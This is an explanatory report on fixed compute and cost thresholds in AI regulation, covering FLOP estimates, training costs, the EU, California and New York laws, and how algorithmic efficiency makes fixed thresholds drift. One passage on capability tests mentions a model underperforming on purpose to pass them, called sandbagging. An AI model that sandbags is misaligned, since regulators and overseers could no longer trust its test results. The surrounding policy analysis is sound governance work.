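# Fixed compute and cost thresholds as triggers for pausing AI training

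## What compute and cost thresholds are and what they trigger

Compute and cost thresholds are rules that impose duties on a developer based on how much computation or money it spends on training an artificial intelligence model. Once a training run crosses the threshold, or the developer can foresee that it will, the developer must notify a government, test the model, publish a safety plan or, in stricter proposals, stop training. The first compute threshold to take effect was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The European Union included one in its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York passed theirs in 2025. Compute thresholds appeal to legislators partly because a developer can estimate computation before training, when there is no model to test.

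Most of these rules use a fixed threshold, a number of operations or dollars that stays the same until someone amends it. A relative threshold is a multiple of something that changes, such as the developer's previous model or the largest run to date. Because chips get cheaper and training methods improve, the models just above a fixed threshold this year may have little in common with those just above it a few years ago.

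### Counting training compute

A modern AI model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts gradually as it processes data. Each arithmetic step in this process, such as one multiplication or addition, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train the model, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one NVIDIA A100, a chip made for this kind of work, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's law, and ten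 thousand years to reach 10^26, the threshold in the American laws. Developers reach these totals in months by running thousands of chips at once.

The usual estimate needs only two facts about a model. Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. As Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, explain, running one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change costs about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

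training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold but well below 10^26. A more detailed count, which includes the extra computation that long passages require, gives 4.06 × 10^25. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those active parameters.

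A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the duration of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips achieve (between 20% and 60% in practice). Meta used 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each with a peak of nearly 10^15 operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of peak, training would have taken about 67 days. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for both estimates, since a large gap between them would point to a mistake or a false report.

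Deciding which computation to count is harder than the arithmetic. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pretraining, the first large stage, in which the model learns to predict its data. They leave out post-training, the later stage that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would exclude post-training too, because it usually adds around 1% more compute (14% in the largest case they found, apart from one small robotics model) and because developers repeat it many times on the same model. But they report that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, which weakens the case for excluding it. The 1% figure is also dated, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20% for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

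Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider must count cumulative compute, including post-training and the generation of private training data, even samples it discarded. It may leave out safety testing, exploratory research and failed experiments in data generation. It may also leave out the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from, a technique known as distillation. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a company could train a teacher above the threshold, never sell it in the EU, and instead market a nearly as capable student that falls below the threshold. The Commission could still classify the student by its capabilities. The guidelines also tolerate an error of 30%, so a model that its provider reports in good faith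 at 9 × 10^24 may actually be above 10^25.

### Putting a price on a run

The simplest estimate of a training run's cost is the number of chip-hours times the price per chip-hour. Meta's 16,384 chips running for 67 days come to about 26 million chip-hours, which would cost about $53 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour and about $105 million at $4. The same run can therefore fall below or above a $100 million threshold, so a law with a dollar figure has to specify whose price applies. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, used the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 1047*.

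Harned cites a rough calculation from the same period by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, which put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at $7–10 million and of 10^26 at $70–100 million. The Llama example gives a higher figure, about $14 million per 10^25 FLOP, even with the lower rental price. Such estimates easily differ by a factor of two because they depend on the assumed rental price and on how fully the chips are used.

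All of these cost thresholds count only the computation in the training run. They exclude salaries, data, earlier experiments and failed runs, so developing a model costs more than the legal measure shows. They also price computation at market rent, which a company that owns its chips does not pay. A "$100 million" threshold in a bill is therefore not the amount a company spends to make the model. This matters little for a trigger as long as every developer leaves out the same items.

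### From notification to a ban

Passing a threshold can have four consequences of very different severity. The lightest is notification, where the developer tells an authority about a current or upcoming run and carries on. In the EU, the provider must notify within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission expects it to estimate the training compute before the large pretraining run starts. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know whether a model will pass the threshold one to three weeks before that run starts. The authority may therefore learn of a model before there is anything to examine.

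A testing duty requires the developer to look for dangerous abilities and, usually, to report what it finds, but training can continue in the meantime. A pause stops training or release until a stated condition is met, whereas a ban has no such condition. A ban based on training compute sets a hard limit that no run may exceed, however safe the developer believes its model to be. A pause can become a ban in practice if nobody knows how to meet its condition.

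Heim and Koessler argue that compute should trigger the lighter measures in this range. They call it a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the harm it might cause, so they would use it to identify models for closer scrutiny and base further measures on the findings. They accept precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided that the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. That condition allows a pause until testing is complete but rules out a hard limit.

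### How a pause clause works

AI developers set their own triggers in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which findings about a model require which safeguards, or a halt. The finding may be a test result that reaches a capability threshold, or the size of the training run.

A clause that halts training needs a trigger, a condition for resuming and someone to decide whether that condition has been met. For example, a framework might stop training at 10^26 FLOP and let it resume once an outside team has tested the model and found it unable to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, with the company's board judging the result. Without the test, the company could resume whenever it liked. If the executives waiting to release the product judged the result instead of the board, they could end the pause when it suited them. Staff must also be able to observe the trigger while there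 is still a run to stop. They can track compute hour by hour, but many capabilities show up only in later tests.

New York has enacted a somewhat similar restriction. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share. A developer that meets these filing and payment requirements may continue training regardless of its test results.

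### The numbers in law

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Does it require a pause? | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations | Notice of training plans, reports on security and test results | No | Revoked in 2025 |
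| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute | Safety protocol and means of shutdown before training | No training until these exist | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Published framework, risk assessments for the state, whistleblower protection | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety protocols, reporting, disclosure statement | Only until the statement is on file | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

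None of the three enacted laws requires a developer to stop training merely because a run has passed a threshold. In the EU, a model that passes the 10^25 threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but the provider may contest this with evidence that the model cannot match the most advanced ones. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can also inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A restriction could keep a model off the market, but it would follow from a decision about that model, not from the threshold itself. The European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still has the original figure, although Bertuzzi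 (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update.

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on entering office. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a working group, and SB 53 followed a year later, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the $100 million cost threshold. It applies once a developer begins a training run of that size, though its heavier duties, which the law firm ZwillGen lists, apply only to large developers.

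New York made a similar change. An earlier text of the RAISE Act on the New York State Senate's website combined 10^26 operations with $100 million in compute cost, and covered models distilled from a model of that size. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on annual revenue above $500 million, the same test as in SB 53, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *The Frontier Act*, a July 2026 federal bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan, also uses 10^26 operations.

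### What the number stands for

Behind the same figure there can be three quite different purposes.

One purpose of a threshold is to mark a level of danger. The 2023 order was about models that might, for instance, help non-experts make biological weapons. The case for using compute for this purpose rests on scaling laws, the observed regularity that models trained with more computation make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater abilities, and greater abilities with greater potential for harm, but each of these relationships is weaker than the one before it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of arithmetic in GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The smaller versions could hardly do it, and the ability appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A threshold meant to mark danger should keep catching models with the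 same dangerous abilities, no matter who trains them or how many there are.

A threshold can also mark how close a model is to the frontier, meaning the most capable models or the largest training runs at the time. The EU's law leans this way, defining "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission says it does not treat this as a fixed level. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Under this kind of threshold, an unchanged model can drop out of scope because others have overtaken it.

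A compute threshold may also serve as a proxy for the developer's size. Large runs cost a great deal, so a high threshold spares universities and start-ups. A statement of support included in a California Legislature analysis of SB 53 presents 10^26 as a way to reach only well-resourced companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. California and New York now also measure size directly, by revenue. When rules target large developers, a small laboratory's dangerous model may escape the heavier duties.

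In 2023, the companies that could afford the largest training runs also had the most capable models, and those were the models people worried about, so it was easy to treat wealthy developers, frontier models and dangerous models as a single target. This stops working once a small company can reproduce an older leading model with a tenth of the computation. The new model is as dangerous as the original was, but it is not near the frontier, and its developer may be one that the law meant to spare. A legislator would lower the threshold to cover this model if the aim were to limit danger, but not if it were to regulate the frontier.

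## How a fixed number changes its meaning over time

How quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated depends on how fast training methods improve, how fast the largest training runs grow, how much more computation a dollar buys each year, and inflation. These rates compound, so a threshold that is suitable when a law passes can be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more three years later.

### Effective compute and the drift formulas

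*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an early 2026 essay by Anson Ho in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a chart with a line showing how capability rises with training compute. A better method shifts the line to the left because the same capability takes less compute, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, or the number of FLOP that the methods of a reference year would have needed for the same result. If methods have become three times as efficient since 2023, a run of 10^26 FLOP today has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP by 2023 standards. The gain is usually called algorithmic efficiency, though it also includes better training data, which Ho thinks may account for most of it.

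Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor *a* each year. After one year a given result takes 1/a of the original compute, after two years 1/a², and after t years 1/a^t. For a threshold of T FLOP, this means:

effective compute of a run at T = T × a^t

training compute needed for the capability that T once marked = T / a^t

Price-performance, the computation that a dollar buys, grows by a factor of *h* each year. After t years, a training run at the threshold T therefore costs 1/h^t as much as it did originally, and a fixed sum of money buys h^t times as many FLOP. Each FLOP also achieves a^t times as much, so the same sum buys (a × h)^t times the effective compute.

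The largest training runs grow by a factor *g* each year. If the largest run today uses F FLOP, the largest in t years will use F × g^t. Setting this equal to T and solving for t gives:

years until the largest run reaches T = ln(T / F) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A negative answer means that the largest run passed T that many years ago.

Inflation matters only for thresholds in dollars. Researchers usually state h, the factor by which computation per dollar grows each year, in constant dollars, which have the same purchasing power every year. But a legal threshold applies to the dollars on the invoice. At an inflation rate of i, the computation that an invoice dollar buys grows by a factor of h / (1 + i) a year.

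### What happens to 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a legislator chose 10^26 FLOP because models trained with that much compute seemed likely to be dangerous. The table shows T / a^t for T = 10^26 FLOP and several values of a.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (a) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
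| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

Researchers have published estimates close to every one of these rates. Rates of 3 and 60 differ by a factor of 20 after one year and 8,000 after three. At $3 an hour for an H100 chip (a typical rent in August 2026), the run after three years would cost about $8 million at a = 3, $1 million at a = 6 and $1,000 at a = 60. The last figure is hard to believe, and the evidence for a = 60 covers too short a period to justify compounding it for three years. But even at a = 3, the capability would by then need less than 10^25 FLOP, so a model with it could stay below the European threshold as well as the American ones.

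Meanwhile, the largest runs were growing towards the threshold. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual estimate, a fifth of 10^26. With g = 5, the formula gives ln(5) / ln(5), or one year. The trend therefore put the first model above the threshold in about March 2024, five months after President Biden's executive order introduced it in October 2023. For the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the formula gives minus 0.43 years, so the trend passed it about five months before GPT-4 came out and well before the AI Act became law.

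### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ

The oldest estimates come from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown calculated in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated a halving time of about nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 to 25 months. A nine-month halving time is a gain of about 2.5 times a year.

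The standard reference for language models is still *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It fits an equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, relating a model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts the next piece of text, to its size, training data and date. The compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which later authors usually round to 3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses the figure as one of its four estimates of efficiency progress. But the data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, so the figure excludes later gains from reinforcement learning and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

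More recent estimates are higher and less certain. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) converts results from many different tests into a single capability scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. Its main estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, with a 95% interval from 2 to 50 across model families. A simpler regression gives 20. Epoch AI also searched for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute, and got a median of 10, with individual results between 2 and 400. It calls this last method quite unreliable, and one comparison shows why. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, xAI's leading model, scored about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million, over a year. The comparison reflects a difference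 between two companies' methods at one moment and has little to do with a year of progress.

The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers have proposed an international ban on the largest training runs. For each of several capability levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks, Scher listed the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line to those models to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach the level fell. The median estimate is a 16-fold fall per year, and the mean, using weights Scher chose himself, is 57-fold.

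Scher's results table suggests that the median is more reliable than the mean. At one capability level, the estimated fall is nearly 30,000 times a year, based on models released within seven months of each other. Without that level, the weighted mean drops from 57 to about 25. A critic in the comments blamed the high result on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for their capabilities. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a mean of 44 and the same median, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections still stand, including that developers may tune later models to do well on benchmarks and that reasoning models shift some compute from training to use. Scher forecast 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The critic's forecast for one capability level worked out at about 13, so by the end they disagreed mainly about the method.

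Part of the gap between 3 and 60 arises because the estimates measure different things. Scher measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how much better methods would improve the most capable models if compute stayed the same. Catching up can be faster because a developer can distil a stronger model into a smaller one and already knows that the capability is achievable. The first drift formula, T × a^t, describes what a developer can newly achieve with T FLOP, so it needs the frontier rate. The second, T / a^t, needs the catch-up rate. Using 60 in the first formula would greatly exaggerate what the next large run can do. As Ho points out, if nobody has trained a model beyond 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but does not enable another 10^25 FLOP run to produce greater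 ones.

Some lower estimates leave out part of the improvement. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) put algorithmic progress at about 1.6 times a year with the amount of data and the model size held fixed. Estimates based on prices can be much higher because they include more than training methods. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given benchmark performance fell 5 to 10 times a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition. Without those two factors, the fall was about 3 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this figure with Epoch AI's eight-month halving and an estimate of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first figure is about running models, Epoch AI's is about training them,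 and Amodei called his a guess.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

All the formulas above assume that better methods help a small run as much as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption. The researchers trained small language models, removed one modern component at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even with other researchers' estimates for what they could not test, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold, whereas the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

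Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. By Ho's account of the results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the typical large run of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. The switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

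If this is right, T / a^t overstates how far the requirement falls for someone who trains with very little compute. A developer with 10^21 FLOP would have gained less from a decade of research than one with 10^26, and a = 60 would look even less plausible at the bottom of the range. The evidence is thin, though, because none of the models in the experiments had more than 30 million parameters and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out distillation, which helps small models the most. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

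The study by Gundlach and colleagues also shows a problem with effective compute as a unit. They consider a series of ever larger models that share one efficient modern design. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but relative to an ordinary Transformer it doesn't grow, because the design is always twice as efficient. A rule in units of effective compute would therefore have to specify a reference method as well as a reference year.

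The estimates differ. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he calls the evidence shoddy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large group of experts, gives 2 to 6. For the question of how soon others can reproduce an existing capability, 3 is probably too low because it comes from pretraining alone, and even the critic of Scher's post thought it was too low.

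### How fast the largest runs grow

Estimates of g vary much less. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, last updated 5 November) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval for the annual factor is 4 to 6. Across that range, going from GPT-4 to 10^26 FLOP takes 11 to 14 months, so the uncertainty hardly affects the first example.

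Most of this growth comes from spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5 times a year and that chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. These rates multiply to 5.2 times a year, close to the observed growth in compute. If its spending grew 3.5 times a year, a developer that spends $40 million on a training run now would pass a fixed $100 million threshold within nine months.

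Recent growth is harder to measure because developers often do not publish their training compute. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, four months later than steady growth of fivefold a year from GPT-4 would predict. There have since been signs of a slowdown. Ho wrote in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks.

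The supply of chips may also hold g down. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. If the largest runs keep growing 5 times a year and do not last longer, each year's largest run will need twice the share of new chips that the previous year's did. Epoch AI nevertheless expects the runs to keep growing at this rate until 2030, and funding is available for now. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists estimates from November 2026 that compute spending is growing 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times at OpenAI, although these totals include more than training.

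### How fast computation gets cheaper

The value of 1.49 for h comes from Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them. This ratio grew by 49% a year in constant dollars, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, and by 45% in ordinary dollars. The difference implies inflation of about 2.8% a year, which is small compared with the other rates. If a legislature raised a $100 million threshold in line with consumer prices for three years, the threshold would reach about $109 million, but the computation it buys would more than triple.

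Growth was uneven around this average. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then about doubled in a year, as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. The price-performance measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision counts as no better. A legal FLOP threshold counts operations without adjusting for precision, so when developers train at lower precision, the FLOP that a dollar buys can grow faster than h.

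These are purchase prices, whereas SB 1047 used market rents. Rents depend on demand and can rise for years. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists H100 contract rents of $2.65–3.30 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.10–2.70 in April 2026, a fall of about a fifth. At Epoch AI's rate of 45% a year, the price of the same computation would have fallen by 60%. However, the H100 is an ageing chip, and h mostly reflects the newer chips that buyers have switched to.

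H100 rents have recently risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites figures from the firm Silicon Data that show H100 rents rising from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August. The newer B200 cost $5.50–5.80, so renting it saves money only if it trains a model nearly twice as fast. Two reports of the same October data from another firm, Ornn, disagree. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts the rise in H100 rents since January at 35%, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), also on iXBT, puts it at 54%. The iXBT article may have confused two measures, because its figures run from 9% to 143%, the same range that Asianet Newsable gives for how far rents exceed the level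 expected after depreciation. At the top of the market, the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

### A rule with two tests

SB 1047 would have applied only to models whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the price at the start of 2026, that run costs $140 million. Other recent prices give quite different totals.

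| H100 price | Per hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, contracts, October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $102–137 million |
| SemiAnalysis, contracts, April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $147–189 million |
| SemiAnalysis, composite index, March 2026 | $2.80 | $196 million |
| Silicon Data, August 2026 | nearly $3 | about $210 million |
| Nebius, on demand, October 2026 | $4.50 | $315 million |

At all of these prices, a run that reaches 10^26 FLOP has already cost more than $100 million, so whether the rule applies depends on the compute test. If the price falls below about $1.43 an hour, a developer can pass 10^26 FLOP for less than $100 million and stay outside the rule, so coverage then depends on the dollar test. The cheapest contracts of October 2025 came within two cents of that price before rents recovered.

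If rents start at $3 an hour and a dollar buys 45% more computation each year, the dollar test would begin to set the trigger after two years. The compute needed to trigger the rule would then rise by 45% a year without any amendment, reaching about 3 × 10^26 FLOP after three more years. In effective compute, the trigger would rise by a factor of 8.7 a year at a = 6. If rents keep rising instead, the compute test would continue to set the trigger, and legislators who relied on a forecast from h alone would have been misled.

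### Too lax for danger, too broad for the frontier

The drift makes a threshold meant to mark danger too lax. In *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, Barnett (2026) considers a regime in which governments ban training above a set amount of compute. He cites the range of 3 to 60 times a year and concludes that governments must lower the threshold once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. Detection also gets harder, because smaller runs need fewer chips, and inspectors are less likely to know about small groups of chips. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough, and limits on compute would no longer work. How soon that might happen depends heavily on the value of a, but Barnett's qualitative point holds as long as a stays above 1.

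A fixed threshold meant to mark the frontier becomes too strict over time, because it covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, criticises the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for this reason, since the compute behind frontier models doubles about every six months. The largest known training run is now 50 times the EU threshold and 5 times the American one. Ansari cites Erben and colleagues, who recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed even 10^26 FLOP by 2030. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the threshold but has no formula for updating it automatically.

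A threshold used as a proxy for a developer's size changes meaning in the same direction, but more slowly. As computation gets cheaper, smaller companies can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP. If a dollar buys 45% more computation each year, the cost of such a run falls by about two thirds in three years. The recent rise in H100 rental prices has delayed this fall for developers who rent them.

No single adjustment can make a threshold track both danger and the frontier. A threshold must be multiplied by g every year to keep its place relative to the largest runs, but divided by a every year to keep marking the same capability. With g = 5 and a = 6, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to rise to 1.3 × 10^28 after three years for the first purpose and fall to 4.6 × 10^23 for the second. These numbers differ by a factor of 27,000, and that factor grows thirtyfold each year.

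## The case for a fixed number as a first filter

Several researchers accept that the capabilities a fixed threshold corresponds to change over time, but still want regulators to use one. They think the threshold should determine only which models are examined, and the results should determine what the developer must do next. If a threshold used this way covers some harmless models, the result is a few unnecessary tests.

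Heim and Koessler make this argument at length. So does *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which comes mainly from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. Heim co-wrote both, so they are not independent opinions. Transformer published a shorter version, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, in October 2024, soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047. All three defend a number that regulators would revise over time and that would stay fixed between revisions.

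### Why compute suits a filter

A developer can estimate compute before training and count it at almost no cost. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the count from its own records without seeing the model's design or data. With a given set of methods, a developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold gets a worse model. A high threshold also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler add that compute correlates with capability and risk, which they call its most important feature and perhaps its most controversial.

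Capability tests come closer to measuring risk but do worse on most of these points. They require an existing model and a lot of work. It is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and a small change in the wording of a question can change the score. Developers can choose the tests that suit them, or make a model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Effective compute has similar problems, because the people calculating it must agree on a measure of performance and then wait for the model's results. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute for now, though they think it can help companies internally.

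This is why they would attach mainly light duties to compute, and say stricter duties call for higher thresholds. Regulators in other fields already use fixed numbers this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a fuller study only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not they have caused harm.

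Transformer argues that if regulators had no threshold and relied only on tests for dangerous capabilities, developers would have to test every new model, including thousands that almost certainly pose no danger. Only the largest companies could afford this. Other filters, such as the number of users, are less closely related to a model's performance, and some can be measured only after release.

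### Why new dangers should appear first in the largest runs

The previous section's formulas show that a given capability needs less training compute every year. There are reasons to think that small developers are not the first to benefit from this. If they were, a fixed threshold would quickly stop working as a filter. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better methods and cheaper chips. The access effect is that an existing level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that the same spending buys a better model, which helps the biggest spenders too.

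In their example, three developers have large, moderate and very small budgets, and at first none can train a model with a certain capability. As efficiency improves, the developer with the largest budget reaches it first, then the one with the moderate budget, then the one with the smallest. By then the first developer has moved on to more capable models. If better methods multiply everyone's effective compute by the same factor, the order of the developers does not change.

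The rates from the previous section give an estimate of how much warning this could provide. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 5 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, ten times the largest known run. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, the leading developer reaches it in ln(10) / ln(15) years, or about ten months. A developer that stays just below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP can rely only on better methods and needs ln(50) / ln(3) years, or about three and a half. The authorities would have more than two and a half years after the capability first appears before it can be reached below the threshold. They would have about 18 months if methods improve sixfold a year, and less than a year if they improve 16-fold.

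Transformer applies this reasoning to what it calls anticipated risks, meaning dangerous abilities that models do not yet have but may soon acquire. It suggests a threshold above the compute used to train GPT-4 and below the compute expected for GPT-5. Developers would test every model above the threshold, and if the tests found nothing dangerous, the regulator could raise it for the next generation.

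### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on compute being the main reason one model is more capable than another. GPT-5 complicates this, since OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than the weaker GPT-4.5. But the filter works as long as the first dangerous model is above the threshold, even if it is not the largest. The largest known run is already well above both the American and European thresholds, so the first dangerous model could use somewhat less compute and still exceed them. This margin grows if the largest runs keep growing and the threshold stays fixed, though the regulator then has more models to examine.

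Pilz and colleagues also assume at first that every developer spends a constant amount, has the same access to better methods and can use only models that it trains itself. Relaxing the first two assumptions mostly strengthens the argument, because the leading companies have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret. The third assumption is a weakness because when a developer publishes a model's parameters, or somebody steals them, other people get the capability without a training run that could be counted.

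On some tasks, more compute also eventually stops helping. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so later improvements have helped smaller developers catch up but done little for the leaders. If a dangerous task has a similar ceiling, the leading developers will probably still reach it first, but once others catch up, the leaders will not have better models to defend against them.

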